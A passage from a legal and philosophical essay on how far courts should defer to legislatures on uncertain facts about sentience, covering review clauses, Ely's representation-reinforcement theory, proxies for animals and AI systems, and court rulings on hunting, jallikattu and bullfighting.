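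This is close to the trial with first-hand evidence that Lord Mance had wanted in *Nicklinson*. He did not discuss one weakness, which is that a trial judge's findings also become outdated, and an appeal court that defers to them may treat the facts as unchanged since the trial. By 2024 about one in twenty deaths in Canada was medically assisted. Opponents regard this as evidence that the trial judge was too confident. Supporters answer, correctly, that a high number doesn't show that anyone died under pressure, but only continued monitoring can show whether anyone did.

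### Writing the next look into the law

Legislators can avoid some of these difficulties by stating in the statute when the matter must be reconsidered. They can do this in several ways, each with different weaknesses.

Under a sunset clause, a law expires on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Legislators must vote to keep the law, but they may do so without giving it much thought. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1974 was meant to be temporary, but it survived in successive versions until a permanent law replaced it in 2000. A law can also lapse for reasons unconnected with the evidence, as the American ban on assault weapons did in 2004 when Congress failed to renew it. Legislators can also postpone the date. In 2021 Canada enacted a two-year exclusion from assisted dying for people whose only condition is a mental illness. Parliament extended the exclusion in 2023 and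 again in 2024, to March 2027. Each delay may have been sensible, since many psychiatrists thought the health system was unprepared, but repeated postponement leaves the question largely unresolved.

A review date requires a fresh examination of a law while leaving it in force. France's 1994 bioethics laws called for a review within five years, but parliament did not complete the revision until 2004. The British working group on transgender people reported on time, but its report changed nothing until the Strasbourg court intervened. A review clause works better if it names the reviewer, lists the data to collect, and requires the government to respond to the findings by a set date.

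A scientific trigger changes the law when the evidence reaches a stated threshold. The drafter who chooses that threshold has to make the judgment about risk that Rudner described. A threshold requiring the "conclusive" findings on causes that the Strasbourg majority looked for in 1998 would never be met. Somebody must also decide whether the evidence has reached the threshold. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 lets ministers extend its protection to invertebrates if they are satisfied, on scientific evidence, that the animals can feel pain or suffer. But the section uses the word "may", so a minister who accepts the evidence can still do nothing.

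A 1993 European Union directive banned the sale of cosmetics with ingredients newly tested on animals from 1998, but allowed the Commission to postpone the ban if scientists had not developed alternatives. The Commission postponed it twice. Later legislation set new dates, and the last part of the ban took effect in 2013, although some alternatives were still missing. Making the ban depend on alternatives had given companies a reason to wait, because they could go on testing for longer if the research went slowly.

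A court's most important choice is what happens if parliament does not act. In 2018 Hungary's Constitutional Court ordered parliament to provide for the recognition of transgender refugees and other foreign residents by 31 December 2018. European Law Blog reports that parliament has still not complied. The order specified no consequence for missing the deadline, so the refugees remained without recognition. The Czech Constitutional Court annulled the surgery requirement with effect from the middle of 2025, so the requirement would end whether or not parliament had written a replacement. Germany took until 2024 to replace its Transsexuals Act, but the delay did less harm because the Constitutional Court had already suspended the worst conditions.

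A sunset clause therefore has opposite effects on protective and exclusionary laws. If legislators neglect to renew a ban on boiling lobsters alive, lobsters lose their protection, but if they neglect to renew a clause excluding lobsters from a protective statute, the statute then covers them. Restaurants that want to keep the exclusion can lobby for a vote before it expires, while lobsters cannot lobby to keep a ban. A drafter who is unsure what lobsters feel could set the exclusion to expire after five years and require an independent report on the evidence before any renewal.

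## Deference when those affected have no political voice

Lobsters, hens and embryos cannot use the usual democratic remedy for a law that harms them, which is to campaign to change it. The best-known argument that courts should defer less in such cases comes from a footnote in the *Carolene Products* judgment on filled milk.

### Footnote four

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938), Justice Stone applied rational-basis review, but he suggested in his fourth footnote that courts might look more closely at laws that restrict voting or other political processes through which people could get bad laws repealed. He also suggested that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" may stop politics from protecting them and so call for a "correspondingly more searching judicial inquiry". Stone said the Court did not need to decide either point, and only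 four of the seven justices who took part joined this part of his opinion.

Law & Liberty's *About Those Strange Citations at the End of Footnote 4* describes the last two cases Stone cited as odd. One concerned a state tax on a national bank and the other a state's limits on the size of lorries, so neither involved a racial or religious minority. But in both, the Court had observed that a state legislature has little political reason to spare outsiders, who cannot vote in its elections. The citations make sense if the footnote was also about people who cannot vote for the legislature that burdens them.

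The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely turned the footnote into a theory, setting out its core in *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (1978) and presenting it most fully in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He called it a "participation-oriented, representation reinforcing approach to judicial review", according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry on him. Elections protect most citizens because a majority can remove representatives who mistreat it, but they do not protect a minority whose support those representatives don't need. Ely thought the founders of the United States wanted the majority to govern in the interest of the whole people. So when officials provide something for people like themselves and deny it to others, a court may demand a convincing explanation. He listed aliens, who generally cannot vote, among the groups that courts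 had rightly protected.

The argument can be stated as follows:

1. Courts defer to elected legislatures largely because voters can correct a legislature's mistakes.
2. Voters mostly correct mistakes that hurt themselves or those they care about.
3. Some laws harm beings that have no vote, for the benefit of people who do.
4. Voters cannot be relied on to correct those laws.
5. So courts should defer less to them.

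The affected group's lack of a political voice mainly weakens the democratic ground for deference. It also slightly weakens the epistemic ground, because legislators have less reason to look for evidence against a factual claim that benefits their voters.

The argument usually supports closer review of exclusionary laws without reducing deference to protective ones. It does not help hunters challenge a hunting ban, because hunters can vote. The Belgian slaughter decrees are a harder case because they protected animals at the expense of religious minorities, whom the footnote expressly mentions. There the argument supports close review of both the decrees' effects on Muslims and Jews and their exemptions for hunting and fishing.

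### *Alajos Kiss*

The Strasbourg Court reaches a similar result by narrowing the margin of appreciation. In 2005 a Hungarian court put Alajos Kiss, who had manic depression, under partial guardianship. It noted that he looked after himself adequately but sometimes wasted money and was occasionally aggressive. Hungary's constitution barred everyone under guardianship from voting, and in 2006 he found his name missing from the electoral register.

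The government compared the ban to a minimum voting age. Mr Kiss replied that the authorities could not reasonably test the maturity of every teenager, but that each adult under guardianship had already had an individual court hearing. The ban covered 0.75 per cent of Hungarians of voting age, which the Court considered a significant number.

In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a wide margin over voting rules, as in *Hirst*, but found no evidence that the Hungarian legislature had ever weighed the competing interests. It also held that the margin is "substantially narrower" when a state restricts the fundamental rights of a particularly vulnerable group that has suffered considerable discrimination. The state then needs "very weighty reasons", because old prejudices can lead legislators to rely on stereotypes instead of assessing people individually.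 The Court unanimously found a violation. According to the Council of Europe, the Hungarian constitution that came into force in 2012 ended the automatic voting ban.

An applicant can still lose when the margin is narrower. In 2021 the Court accepted a Danish voting ban that applied only to people whom a judge had individually deprived of legal capacity.

*Alajos Kiss* relies on past discrimination, while Ely's theory concerns whether politics is working now. The judgment also protects people who already have Convention rights, so it does not apply directly to animals. But the Court objected to treating everyone with a mental or intellectual disability as a single class, and a similar objection could be made to the Animal Welfare Act 2006. The Act leaves out invertebrates, a category that includes both octopuses and sponges. A court could find that category too crude without holding that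 any of its members has rights.

### Beings that can never vote

Hungary could allow Mr Kiss to vote, but no reform could enable animals to do so. Several political theorists have argued, for different reasons, that animals should be represented anyway.

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue in *Zoopolis* (2011) that domesticated animals belong to human society because people brought them into it and made them dependent. They conclude that these animals should count as citizens, with people who know them well interpreting what they want. The argument draws on work on disability, which holds that someone can be a citizen while relying on others to express her preferences. Wild animals, on this account, belong to communities of their own. A hen would then be part of the "whole people" whom Ely's legislators must serve, while a lobster in the sea would be more like one of the outsiders in the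 cases Stone cited.

Robert Garner relies on the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects has a claim to have them considered. An animal need not understand a law to be affected by it, so the principle covers lobsters as well as hens. The principle is very demanding, though, because it would also give foreigners and future generations a claim to have their interests considered in many national decisions.

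Alasdair Cochrane, in *Sentientist Politics* (2018), proposes dedicated representatives for animals in the legislature, because politicians who answer only to human voters have little incentive to protect animals. With such representatives, a court would have more reason to defer to the legislature, since somebody would have spoken for the animals before the vote. The nearest existing example is probably the Dutch Party for the Animals, which has had seats in parliament since 2006, but its members also depend on human voters.

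Jessica Eisen's argument is more legal. According to Reddy's *Article Review*, she surveys eight countries whose constitutions already protect animals, including Germany, India and Brazil, and bases constitutional protection on the ideal of protecting a state's most vulnerable members. A judge in one of these countries can rely on the constitution instead of a theory of representation. But Eisen and Jordan note in *Constitutional law and animals* (2025) that such provisions generally set goals for the state and do not give animals rights that courts can enforce.

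### Does the argument assume that the being has interests?

In *Is Carolene Products Obsolete?*, Strauss (2010) finds the footnote's theory attractive but says it has faced "telling criticisms". In one of the best known, Laurence Tribe argued in 1980 that courts cannot repair the political process without making moral judgments of their own, because they must first decide whether a group lost through prejudice or because the majority had good reason to act against it.

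This criticism is more serious when the being's status is disputed. Stones have no interests, so leaving them unrepresented is not a failure of democracy. If a legislature has decided that lobsters have no interests either, a court that reviews the law more closely because lobsters lack a voice seems to have rejected that decision before its review begins.

The objection is weak for hens and foxes, because hardly anyone denies that they can suffer. It is stronger for lobsters, but a court can look more closely at a law without first deciding that lobsters feel pain. It need only find that they are what Jonathan Birch calls "sentience candidates", beings whose sentience is a realistic possibility based on evidence but is not established. Lobsters meet that standard. A court that asks the legislature to explain how it treats sentience candidates still takes a position on the evidence, but a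 modest one.

That reply does not settle how much a lobster's pain should count if it is real. People who eat lobsters may be biased on that question, and so may judges, since many of them eat lobsters too.

### Ely and the unborn

Ely himself raised the comparison with the unborn. In *The Wages of Crying Wolf* (1973), he criticised *Roe v Wade*, in which the Supreme Court had recognised a constitutional right to abortion that year, although he would have voted for a law much like the scheme the Court laid down. He considered whether footnote four could justify the ruling, given how few women sat in legislatures. He thought this might be relevant to laws favouring men over women, but noted that "no fetuses sit in our legislatures". Both women and the unborn had champions, whose repeated political fights had led to various compromises. If a court had to choose the group less able to protect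 itself, he thought, it could hardly choose women.

Ely was arguing that footnote four did not support *Roe*, not that courts should strike down laws permitting abortion. But anyone who wants closer review of a law that excludes lobsters has to explain why their argument doesn't also apply to a law that permits abortion.

One possible answer is that only sentient beings have interests, so the argument covers lobsters but not early embryos. According to *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026), Birch counts human foetuses as sentience candidates from the second trimester, so this answer would still leave later abortions open to closer review. It also won't persuade people who think an embryo has an interest in its future life even if it feels nothing. A court that relied on this answer would take sides on the kind of question that *Vo* left to states.

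A better approach is to consider who bears the burden of the protection. Protecting a foetus restricts a pregnant woman, and legislatures excluded women for most of their history. Concern about missing voices therefore supports careful review on behalf of both, but it does not settle whose interests should prevail. A ban on boiling lobsters alive burdens restaurants and diners, who have no such history of exclusion.

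This answer accepts that the argument applies to the unborn, as an honest defender of the argument probably must. The parallel is closest for research on embryos outside the body, where no woman is pregnant. A legislature that permits such research should therefore also have to give reasons, and Britain's could cite the Warnock report.

### Proxies and judges

Anyone who represents animals will be a human with their own interests. A charity may choose the campaign that raises the most money, and a farmers' union may claim that nobody cares more about hens than the people who keep them, but the hens cannot dismiss either representative. In *Listening beyond the human*, a review of Birch's *The Edge of Sentience*, Demir (2026) supports seats or speaking roles for people who represent animals, but quotes W. E. B. Du Bois's remark that "only the sufferer knows his sufferings". Du Bois was arguing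 for giving excluded people the vote, so his remark poses a difficulty for anyone who proposes a proxy instead.

Evidence can correct some of the claims that proxies make about those they represent. Researchers have measured how hard a hen will push against a door to reach a nest box, and a proxy who claims that hens don't care about nests has to explain the results. There is no such evidence of what an embryo wants, which makes it much easier for a proxy to attribute her own views to it.

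Judges do not represent the absent party either. Ely acknowledged that most American judges, like most legislators, were white men, and that they were no less prone than legislators to flattering generalisations about their own group. Doerfler and Moyn (2022) go further, finding little historical and no theoretical basis for believing that courts overcome entrenched discrimination better than legislatures do. The history of animal protection partly supports them. Parliaments have banned hunting with dogs and slaughter without stunning, while courts have done little on their own initiative. However, two dissenting judges in New York would have allowed habeas corpus to be used to help Happy, a zoo elephant.

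But the costs of those two bans fell mainly on small groups. Legislatures seem more reluctant to pass a ban when most consumers would have to pay for it, as Ely's theory would predict. The European Union's ban on barren battery cages for hens, in force since 2012, is an important exception.

Ely thought that when neither legislatures nor courts can be trusted to generalise about outsiders, a court should require a law's categories to fit its purpose as closely as practicable, rather than make the legislature's choice again. If a law protects fish but excludes lobsters because they supposedly feel nothing, a court could ask whether the evidence of feeling is weaker for lobsters than for fish, without deciding how much either animal matters.

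### Remedies short of striking a law down

The doubts about proxies and judges are mainly reasons not to let them make the final decision. These doubts count less against remedies that require the legislature or government to consider the absent party's interests and then decide for itself.

Birch holds that it is reckless or negligent to create risks of suffering for a sentience candidate without considering which precautions would be proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that someone can easily consider the question and still reject the obvious answer on poor grounds. A duty to give reasons is therefore useful only if somebody can check those reasons, as the EU courts do under *Pfizer*.

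Courts can appoint someone to speak for a party without first settling its status. American courts have let guardians represent unborn children in inheritance disputes, even though the child's rights generally depended on its being born alive. From 1992 to 2010, the Swiss canton of Zurich had an official lawyer for animals in cruelty cases, who once unsuccessfully represented a pike that an angler had taken about ten minutes to land. In 2010, about 70 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to require such a lawyer in every canton. That was a legitimate democratic decision, but it also shows how hard it can be to persuade voters to pay for an advocate who may act against them.

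American federal law requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects in an impact statement before approving them. The Supreme Court has held that this law forbids uninformed decisions but does not forbid unwise ones. A similar statement on animals would show what officials knew, although an agency can hide an inconvenient finding in a very long document.

In 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed government rules that allowed farmers to keep hens in small-group cages. A statute required the government to consult an animal protection commission before issuing the rules, but it did so only when it already regarded the text as settled. The Court held that this breached the statute and the constitution's commitment to protecting animals, and it gave the government time to replace the rules. It could reach this decision without ruling on how much space a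 hen needs. Because the state of Rhineland-Palatinate had brought the case, the Court also did not have to decide whether animals can sue.

If courts require only sincere consultation, a government can meet that requirement and still allow hens to be kept in cages. This is a serious defect for anyone convinced that the hens are suffering. But to go further, a court would need a better justification for speaking on the hens' behalf than judges have so far been able to give.

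### AI systems and their makers

Unlike a hen, an AI system that might be sentient could argue on its own behalf. Developers can train a system either to claim feelings or to deny them, so neither statement is good evidence without independent knowledge of how the system works, even though Du Bois's remark might seem to favour listening to the system's arguments. A legislature that receives many eloquent pleas from an AI system may have learned only what its developer or a user wanted it to write.

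The companies that make AI systems lobby legislators and know more about the systems than anybody else, as farmers often do about their animals. But they would have to pay for any duties owed to the systems. They might also gain from recognition, for instance if legal personhood for a system let them shift liability for the damage it causes. So a court should not treat a company's evidence to a committee as representation of the system, whichever side the company takes.

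Giving an excluded group the vote is normally the best way to end its exclusion, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong explain why this could have radical results for AI. Many philosophers accept that beings with at least a human capacity for conscious practical deliberation deserve equal rights, and it is not unreasonable to predict that AI systems will soon have that capacity. If each system then had a vote, a company could win an election by making copies of its system. An independent advocate with access to the developer's records could represent the system's possible interests without giving its owner any votes.

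## Hunting, jallikattu and bullfighting in the courts

Courts have considered animal suffering at length in disputes about old customs in which people chase, fight or kill animals for sport. Some legislatures have banned these customs and others have protected them, and the cases show courts deferring to both choices. In *DPP v Wright* (2009), the English High Court called the time Parliament had spent on hunting "virtually unprecedented" in the modern era.

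### What the Burns Inquiry found

In December 1999 the Home Secretary asked a committee of five, chaired by Lord Burns, to inquire into hunting with dogs in England and Wales. Hansard (2000) records the government's position that Parliament should decide whether hunting was right or wrong. The government therefore did not ask the committee to consider ethics or recommend whether to ban hunting. Governments rarely separate the facts from the moral question so clearly before they legislate.

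The Committee of Inquiry into Hunting with Dogs (2000) commissioned research and held public seminars on the drafts. It estimated that 6,000 to 8,000 full-time jobs depended on hunting, about 700 of them with the hunts themselves. It expected a ban to cause painful losses for some people and places, but thought the rural economy would make up for most of them within ten years.

The evidence about the animals was much thinner. Scientists had found that hunted deer had almost no carbohydrate left in their muscles by the end of a chase. Most agreed that deer probably suffer in the final stages, but they disagreed about when the suffering begins. There was little comparable work on foxes, hares or mink. The committee was still satisfied that being chased, caught and killed by hounds "seriously compromises the welfare of the fox", and it reached a similar view about digging foxes out of the ground.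 Lord Burns later told the House of Lords that this did not mean hunting was cruel, because there was not enough evidence to say so.

Because farmers would go on killing foxes after a ban, the committee compared hunting with the legal methods they would realistically use. It tentatively concluded that shooting foxes at night with a lamp and a rifle, if done properly, was better for their welfare than hunting. It was less confident about shotguns in daylight and particularly worried about snares. In upland areas, where there were fewer alternatives, foxes might be worse off under a ban.

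Both sides could quote the report because it found that hunting harms the foxes that hounds pursue, but did not find that foxes as a whole would suffer less without hunting.

### What the judges left to Parliament

The government's 2002 bill would have banned deer hunting and hare coursing but let fox hunting continue under licence. Hunters would have had to show that they were preventing serious damage and that no other method was likely to cause significantly less suffering. The House of Commons replaced this scheme with a ban, which became the Hunting Act 2004 without the approval of the House of Lords. Hunters challenged the Act, and their case reached five Law Lords.

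In the House of Lords' *R (Countryside Alliance) v Attorney General* (2007), the hunters' best argument went roughly as follows:

1. Foxes are a pest, and farmers have to cull them.
2. If hounds no longer kill some of them, farmers will shoot or snare more.
3. Some of those foxes will escape wounded and die slowly, whereas a fox that hounds catch dies quickly.
4. So nobody has shown that the ban reduces suffering.

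Lord Bingham accepted the first point and much of the third. But he doubted that anyone could calculate relative suffering precisely, even with better science, and called the degree of suffering "unknowable". He thought it common sense that the chase and the kill cause some suffering. Parliament had added the moral judgment that people should not make animals suffer for sport. He held that this was "pre-eminently" a case for respecting what the Commons had decided.

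This answer works only if the objection is to the reason for causing suffering as well as the amount. A person can consistently accept that a farmer's bad shot sometimes hurts a fox more than hounds would, and still think it wrong to hurt a fox for fun. The hunters' argument doesn't count against that view, but it would be a serious objection to a law meant only to make foxes better off, since such a law fails if foxes end up worse off.

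So Parliament's purpose mattered a great deal, but the Act does not state one, and the judges had to work it out. Lord Bingham conceded that hardly anyone in Parliament had expressed the moral aim as the lower courts described it. He inferred it from the Commons' rejection of the licensing scheme, for which he could see no other explanation. The inference is plausible, since it was well known why people opposed hunting. But it means the judges supplied part of the reason to which they then deferred, and it is easier to hold a legislature to its reasons when it has stated them itself.

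Lord Bingham also relied on this purpose to find that the ban went no further than needed. He reasoned that if Parliament's object was to end the killing of these animals for sport, only a ban could achieve it. That is true, but almost any ban passes the test if its object is to end the thing it bans. If the court had described the object as reducing suffering, it would have had to consider licensing seriously.

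### Lord Brown's doubts

Lord Brown agreed that the hunters should lose, but he gave the facts more weight. He thought the evidence showed that hunting causes foxes some suffering, but that nobody could prove or disprove that it causes more than the alternatives. In his view, this substantially undermined the ban's first aim of reducing unnecessary suffering and left the ban dependent on the majority's moral objection to hunting.

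He thought that was enough to justify a slight interference with property, such as stopping people from hunting on their own land. It would not have been enough if the hunters could have relied on the right to private life, as he wished they could. He wrote that most people think adultery is wrong and that it often causes suffering, but an intolerant majority could not ban it and call the ban "necessary in a democratic society". None of the five judges found that hunting, a public spectacle, fell within private life as Strasbourg had defined it, so the stricter test did not apply.

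Lord Brown was correct that the strength of a right should affect how far a moral objection can justify restricting it. His comparison with adultery is less convincing, because hunting, like slaughter without stunning in Belgium, affects an animal as well as the people who take part.

Baroness Hale rejected the idea that judges could decline to decide the matter because it was a moral one. Parliament had told the courts to decide whether its laws were compatible with the Convention, and moral disagreement "does not let us off the hook". But she thought British judges should not second-guess Parliament where Strasbourg would probably leave a matter to the state. The Supreme Court took a similar approach years later in *Elan-Cane*.

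### Strasbourg and the hunting ban

In *Friend, the Countryside Alliance and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously declared the hunters' complaint inadmissible, so it did not reach a full judgment. They accepted that hunting was a core part of the applicants' lives, but not that it fell within their private life or that hunters were a minority like the Sámi or Roma.

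On freedom of assembly, the Court held that the ban restricted one activity for which hunters assembled, not the right to assemble. It added that the ban would have been justified even if it had interfered with that right. The Court considered that the ban protected morals because it aimed to stop people from killing animals for sport in a way that "the legislature judged to cause suffering" and to be ethically objectionable. This wording combines an empirical judgment about what animals feel with a moral judgment about what people should do. The Court then used its formula from *Handyside* about national authorities' contact with the "vital forces" of their countries, which supports deference only on the moral judgment.

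The Burns Inquiry mattered more in the complaint about property. The applicants said that the ban had no rational basis because the inquiry had not found unnecessary suffering. The Court replied that the inquiry's hearings and Parliament's long debate, which considered several proposals, entitled the Commons to legislate as it did. The inquiry helped the government without resolving the factual question, because it showed that MPs knew what was uncertain when they voted. That is a good reason to respect their moral choice, but it does not make their view of the facts more likely to be right.

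The judges were more willing to check factual claims about the hunters than about the foxes. The hunters had predicted heavy losses, but by 2006 the government could show the Court of Appeal that hunts were meeting in greater numbers than ever and following an artificial scent. The Strasbourg court relied on this finding both to show that hunters could still assemble and to support Parliament's decision not to compensate them.

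Courts may not always be able to cite trail hunting, in which hounds follow a laid scent, as an alternative to hunting live foxes. The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to ban trail hunting because critics say that hunts use it as cover for chasing live foxes. If Parliament passes such a ban and hunters challenge it, the government would also need a different main justification. Following a laid scent need not hurt a fox, so the government would have to rely on a claim about how often hunts chase one. Police and court records can help test that claim, and judges would have less reason to defer on it than on whether hunting for sport is wrong.

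### Jallikattu before 2014 and after

In jallikattu, a sport held during the Pongal harvest festival in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, men try to hold on to a fleeing bull. A 2009 state law allowed and regulated the contests. The Animal Welfare Board of India, a statutory body, and the campaign group PETA went to court to stop them.

In the Supreme Court of India's *Animal Welfare Board of India v. A. Nagaraja* (2014), two judges held that jallikattu contests broke the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Act, which the national parliament passed in 1960. They relied on reports that described bulls as frightened, exhausted and injured. In their view, the bull's anatomy made it unfit to perform at all. They noted that the Act exempts food and experiments, which they explained as necessities, but not entertainment. They also said that courts must look after the rights of animals because animals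 cannot do so themselves.

The ruling was less of a defeat for elected government than it seems, because the judges struck down a state legislature's law by enforcing a national one. Under the Indian constitution, a national law normally prevails over a conflicting state law on a subject that both levels of government may regulate. But the judges went further, deciding that jallikattu "as practised now" had never been part of Tamil culture, because true Tamil tradition was to embrace the bull, not to overpower it.

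After mass protests in Chennai in January 2017, Tamil Nadu amended the 1960 Act, as it applied in the state, to allow jallikattu. Maharashtra did the same for bullock-cart races, and Karnataka for kambala, a race between male buffaloes. All three amendments received the Indian president's assent, which lets a state law prevail over a conflicting national law on subjects where both levels of government can legislate. Tamil Nadu said its law would preserve cultural heritage and ensure the survival and well-being of native breeds of bulls.

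In *Animal Welfare Board of India v. Union of India* (2023), five judges of the Supreme Court of India upheld the jallikattu amendments. They disagreed with the 2014 ruling on culture, according to LiveLaw's *'Century Old Practice'* (2023). Lal's *SC backs TN position on Jallikattu* quotes them as saying that people had held jallikattu for at least a century and that the court "will not disrupt the view of the legislature" about heritage. Verdictum's *Supreme Court Upholds 'Jallikattu'* reports that they also held that the amendment and the rules made under it had overcome the defects identified earlier concerning cruelty.

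### What had changed in the facts?

In 2014 the state law conflicted with a national one and lacked the presidential assent that could have saved it, but by 2023 it had that assent. A court could have reached opposite results for that reason alone, without changing its view of how the bulls were treated. The amendment's importance was clear again in December 2024, when a court in Assam stopped buffalo and bulbul fights that the state had tried to allow by executive order, without amending the Act.

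The evidence about the bulls had changed much less. The 2014 judges had treated the bull's anatomy as a reason to end the contests altogether, and rules that stop people from pulling its tail don't change its anatomy. The judges had also found serious cruelty after several years of regulation under the 2009 law, so the existence of new rules was weak evidence that the bulls were now better off. The court heard the case over six days in November and December 2022, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Judgement Matrix*. By then, organisers had held several seasons of jallikattu under the new law, and independent reports from those events would have been much better evidence than the text of the rules.

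Supporters of the 2023 ruling can reply that a law does not become invalid because some people break it, and that officials should punish those who do. This is a fair point about isolated breaches, but it is less persuasive if cruelty is part of how the contest works, as the 2014 judges believed. *Supreme Court flip allowing controversial animal sports shifts responsibility for policing cruelty* (Chakraborty, 2023) points out that the ruling moves the task of preventing cruelty from judges to the executive. State governments that had just legalised the sport under popular pressure may be reluctant to find fault with it.

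The Animal Welfare Board had changed sides too. It began the later case as a petitioner against the sport but supported the governments during the hearing, mainly because it had drawn up guidelines to prevent suffering. One of its members, the lawyer Anjali Sharma, continued that petition alone, and the court also heard petitions from other challengers. SCC Online reports that the court said an animal cannot itself claim the constitutional right to equality, but a person may challenge an animal welfare law on its behalf. Private citizens and campaign groups can therefore still bring a challenge when an official body changes its mind.

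Neither ruling separated the two grounds for deference well. In 2014 the judges were well placed to assess reports of injured bulls, but had little authority to tell Tamils what their traditions were. The 2023 court corrected that mistake by leaving the question of heritage to the state legislature, but that gave it no reason to ask for less evidence about the animals.

### Bullfighting in France and Spain

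French law makes serious cruelty to a captive animal a crime, but exempts bullfights in places with an "uninterrupted local tradition", mostly in the south. Campaigners argued that this broke the principle of equality, because the same act was a crime in Paris and lawful in Nîmes. In September 2012 the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French statutes, upheld the exemption. It reasoned that parliament had wanted to leave established traditions alone, and that limiting the exemption to places with such traditions fitted that aim. It left ordinary courts to decide which places qualified.

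The exemption itself suggests that a bullfight would otherwise count as cruelty, so the Conseil had little factual dispute to resolve and needed no evidence about bulls. The ruling therefore rests on the democratic ground alone. It also shows that an equality argument achieves little when it compares towns. The campaigners could not rely on any right of the bull, although a bull would suffer as much in Paris as it does in Nîmes.

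The Catalan parliament voted to ban bullfights in 2010, by 68 votes to 55 with nine abstentions. The ban did not cover the *correbous*, local festivals at which people run with bulls or fix burning torches to the animals' horns, and parliament soon passed a separate law to regulate them. Conservative senators challenged the ban, and the Spanish Constitutional Court struck it down in October 2016 by eight votes to three.

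The Court accepted that Catalonia could regulate public spectacles and protect animals, but held that a complete ban interfered with the national government's responsibility for the common cultural heritage, because national laws had declared bullfighting part of that heritage. The first of these laws dated from 2013, three years after the Catalan vote. The judges decided only that the power to end bullfighting lay with the national parliament, and did not decide whether bullfighting is cruel or whether cruelty would justify a ban. In October 2025 the lower house of that parliament refused to consider a citizens' bill to repeal the 2013 law.

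One can defend this ruling as an ordinary decision on the division of powers, but a heritage law can make such a decision much less neutral than it looks. If a national majority can take a question away from a region by calling the practice heritage, the court has deferred to the majority's view of the practice without examining it.

### Colombia's changing answers

The Colombian Constitutional Court has been the most active and least consistent of these courts. In 2010 it reviewed a clause that exempted bullfights, cockfights and similar events from the country's animal protection law. It upheld the exemption but ruled that the events could continue only where they were an established tradition, that the authorities had to reduce the worst suffering, and that public money could not fund new venues built only for them.

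In 2012 the Court held that towns could not ban bullfights on their own authority, and in 2013 it ordered Bogotá to allow them in its bullring again. In 2017, because Congress had not acted on the 2010 ruling, the Court struck down the clause that protected bullfights from criminal penalties for cruelty, but it delayed the effect for two years to give Congress time to legislate. In 2018 the Court annulled that decision because it conflicted with the 2010 ruling.

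Colombia's Congress voted in 2024 to end bullfighting from 2027, and the lower house approved the bill by 93 votes to 2. Supporters of bullfighting challenged the law. In September 2025 the Constitutional Court upheld it and extended the ban to spectacles Congress had left out, including cockfights and *corralejas*, in which crowds enter a makeshift ring with a bull.

The extension is hard to defend on democratic grounds, because Congress had not voted for it. The best argument for it is that Congress had accepted the reason for protecting bulls in a bullring and had no good reason to ignore the same suffering elsewhere. Congress could answer that many more people in poor rural areas enjoy cockfights and *corralejas*, and that it preferred to act gradually.

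Lord Bingham accepted that kind of answer about the English hunting ban, which exempts the hunting of rats and rabbits and does not cover shooting or fishing. He observed that for nearly two hundred years British legislators had dealt with the most pressing problem of the day, and that an incomplete reform could still have a moral basis. This reasoning can be used to answer a hunter who objects to the protection of foxes, but it does not justify excluding rats.

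### Does deference only ratify the vote?

| Ruling | What the court reviewed | Evidence about the animals | Result | Did the court defer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Strasbourg (2007, 2009) | National ban on hunting with dogs | Official inquiry, with the comparison to shooting unresolved | Ban upheld | Yes, mainly on morals |
| India (2014) | State law allowing jallikattu | Reports of fear and injury at events | Contests stopped | Not to the state, but the court enforced a national law |
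| India (2023) | Amended state laws | Mainly the new rules | Contests allowed | Yes, on heritage and largely on cruelty |
| France (2012) | Exemption for local bullfights | None needed | Exemption upheld | Yes, on tradition |
| Spain (2016) | Catalan ban on bullfights | None needed | Ban struck down | Not to Catalonia, but to national heritage laws |
| Colombia (2010) | Exemption for bullfights and similar events | Suffering accepted | Exemption kept with conditions | In part |
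| Colombia (2025) | National ban on bullfights | Suffering accepted | Ban upheld and extended | On the ban, but not on what it left out |

A sceptic could say that the majority won every case in this table. The courts upheld the hunting ban that British MPs had voted for and the exemption that French legislators had made for bullfighting. In India, jallikattu was unlawful until state legislatures voted to allow it. Even in Spain, the national majority prevailed over the Catalan one.

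Much of this is to be expected if courts leave moral questions to elected representatives on democratic grounds. The results should then follow the votes and differ between countries that vote differently. The suspicion is damaging only if courts also let the vote settle the facts. The English judges did fairly well here, since they had an official inquiry, agreed that it showed some harm to foxes, and said openly what it had left unresolved. The Indian judges of 2023 did worse, because they accepted, without good evidence of how the bulls were faring, that new rules had dealt with the cruelty.

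Another way to test the suspicion is to ask what could have made the winning side lose. The hunting judgments contain several answers. Lord Brown would have found against the ban if a more important right had been at stake, and Lord Bingham gave less weight to old laws that no longer reflected public opinion, such as those in *Dudgeon*. The French ruling contains a narrower answer, that a town without the tradition cannot hold a bullfight. It is difficult to find any answer in the 2023 judgment on heritage. If a court accepts whatever a legislature calls culture, and treats the legislature's rules as proof that it has dealt with cruelty, the court cannot tell a justified exemption from an unjustified one.

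Bulls, unlike hunters, cannot vote, so courts also have a reason to scrutinise an exemption from animal cruelty law more closely than a ban, at least on the facts. In 2010, for example, Colombia's Constitutional Court let Congress and the towns that practised bullfighting judge the tradition's value, but required the authorities to reduce the animals' suffering, something that could be checked later.

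## Leaving the legal personhood of animals to legislatures

Courts can rule on bullfighting without deciding whether bulls have rights. Lawyers for chimpanzees and elephants in American zoos have asked judges to go further and recognise these animals as legal persons, entities that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Most of the judges have refused and told the lawyers to take the question to the legislature. They give three different reasons, often without distinguishing between them.

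### Why the lawyers chose habeas corpus

Habeas corpus is a writ, or court order, that makes a jailer justify a detention before a judge. If he can't, the judge frees the prisoner. The writ developed over centuries in English law and can be used against private captors as well as the state.

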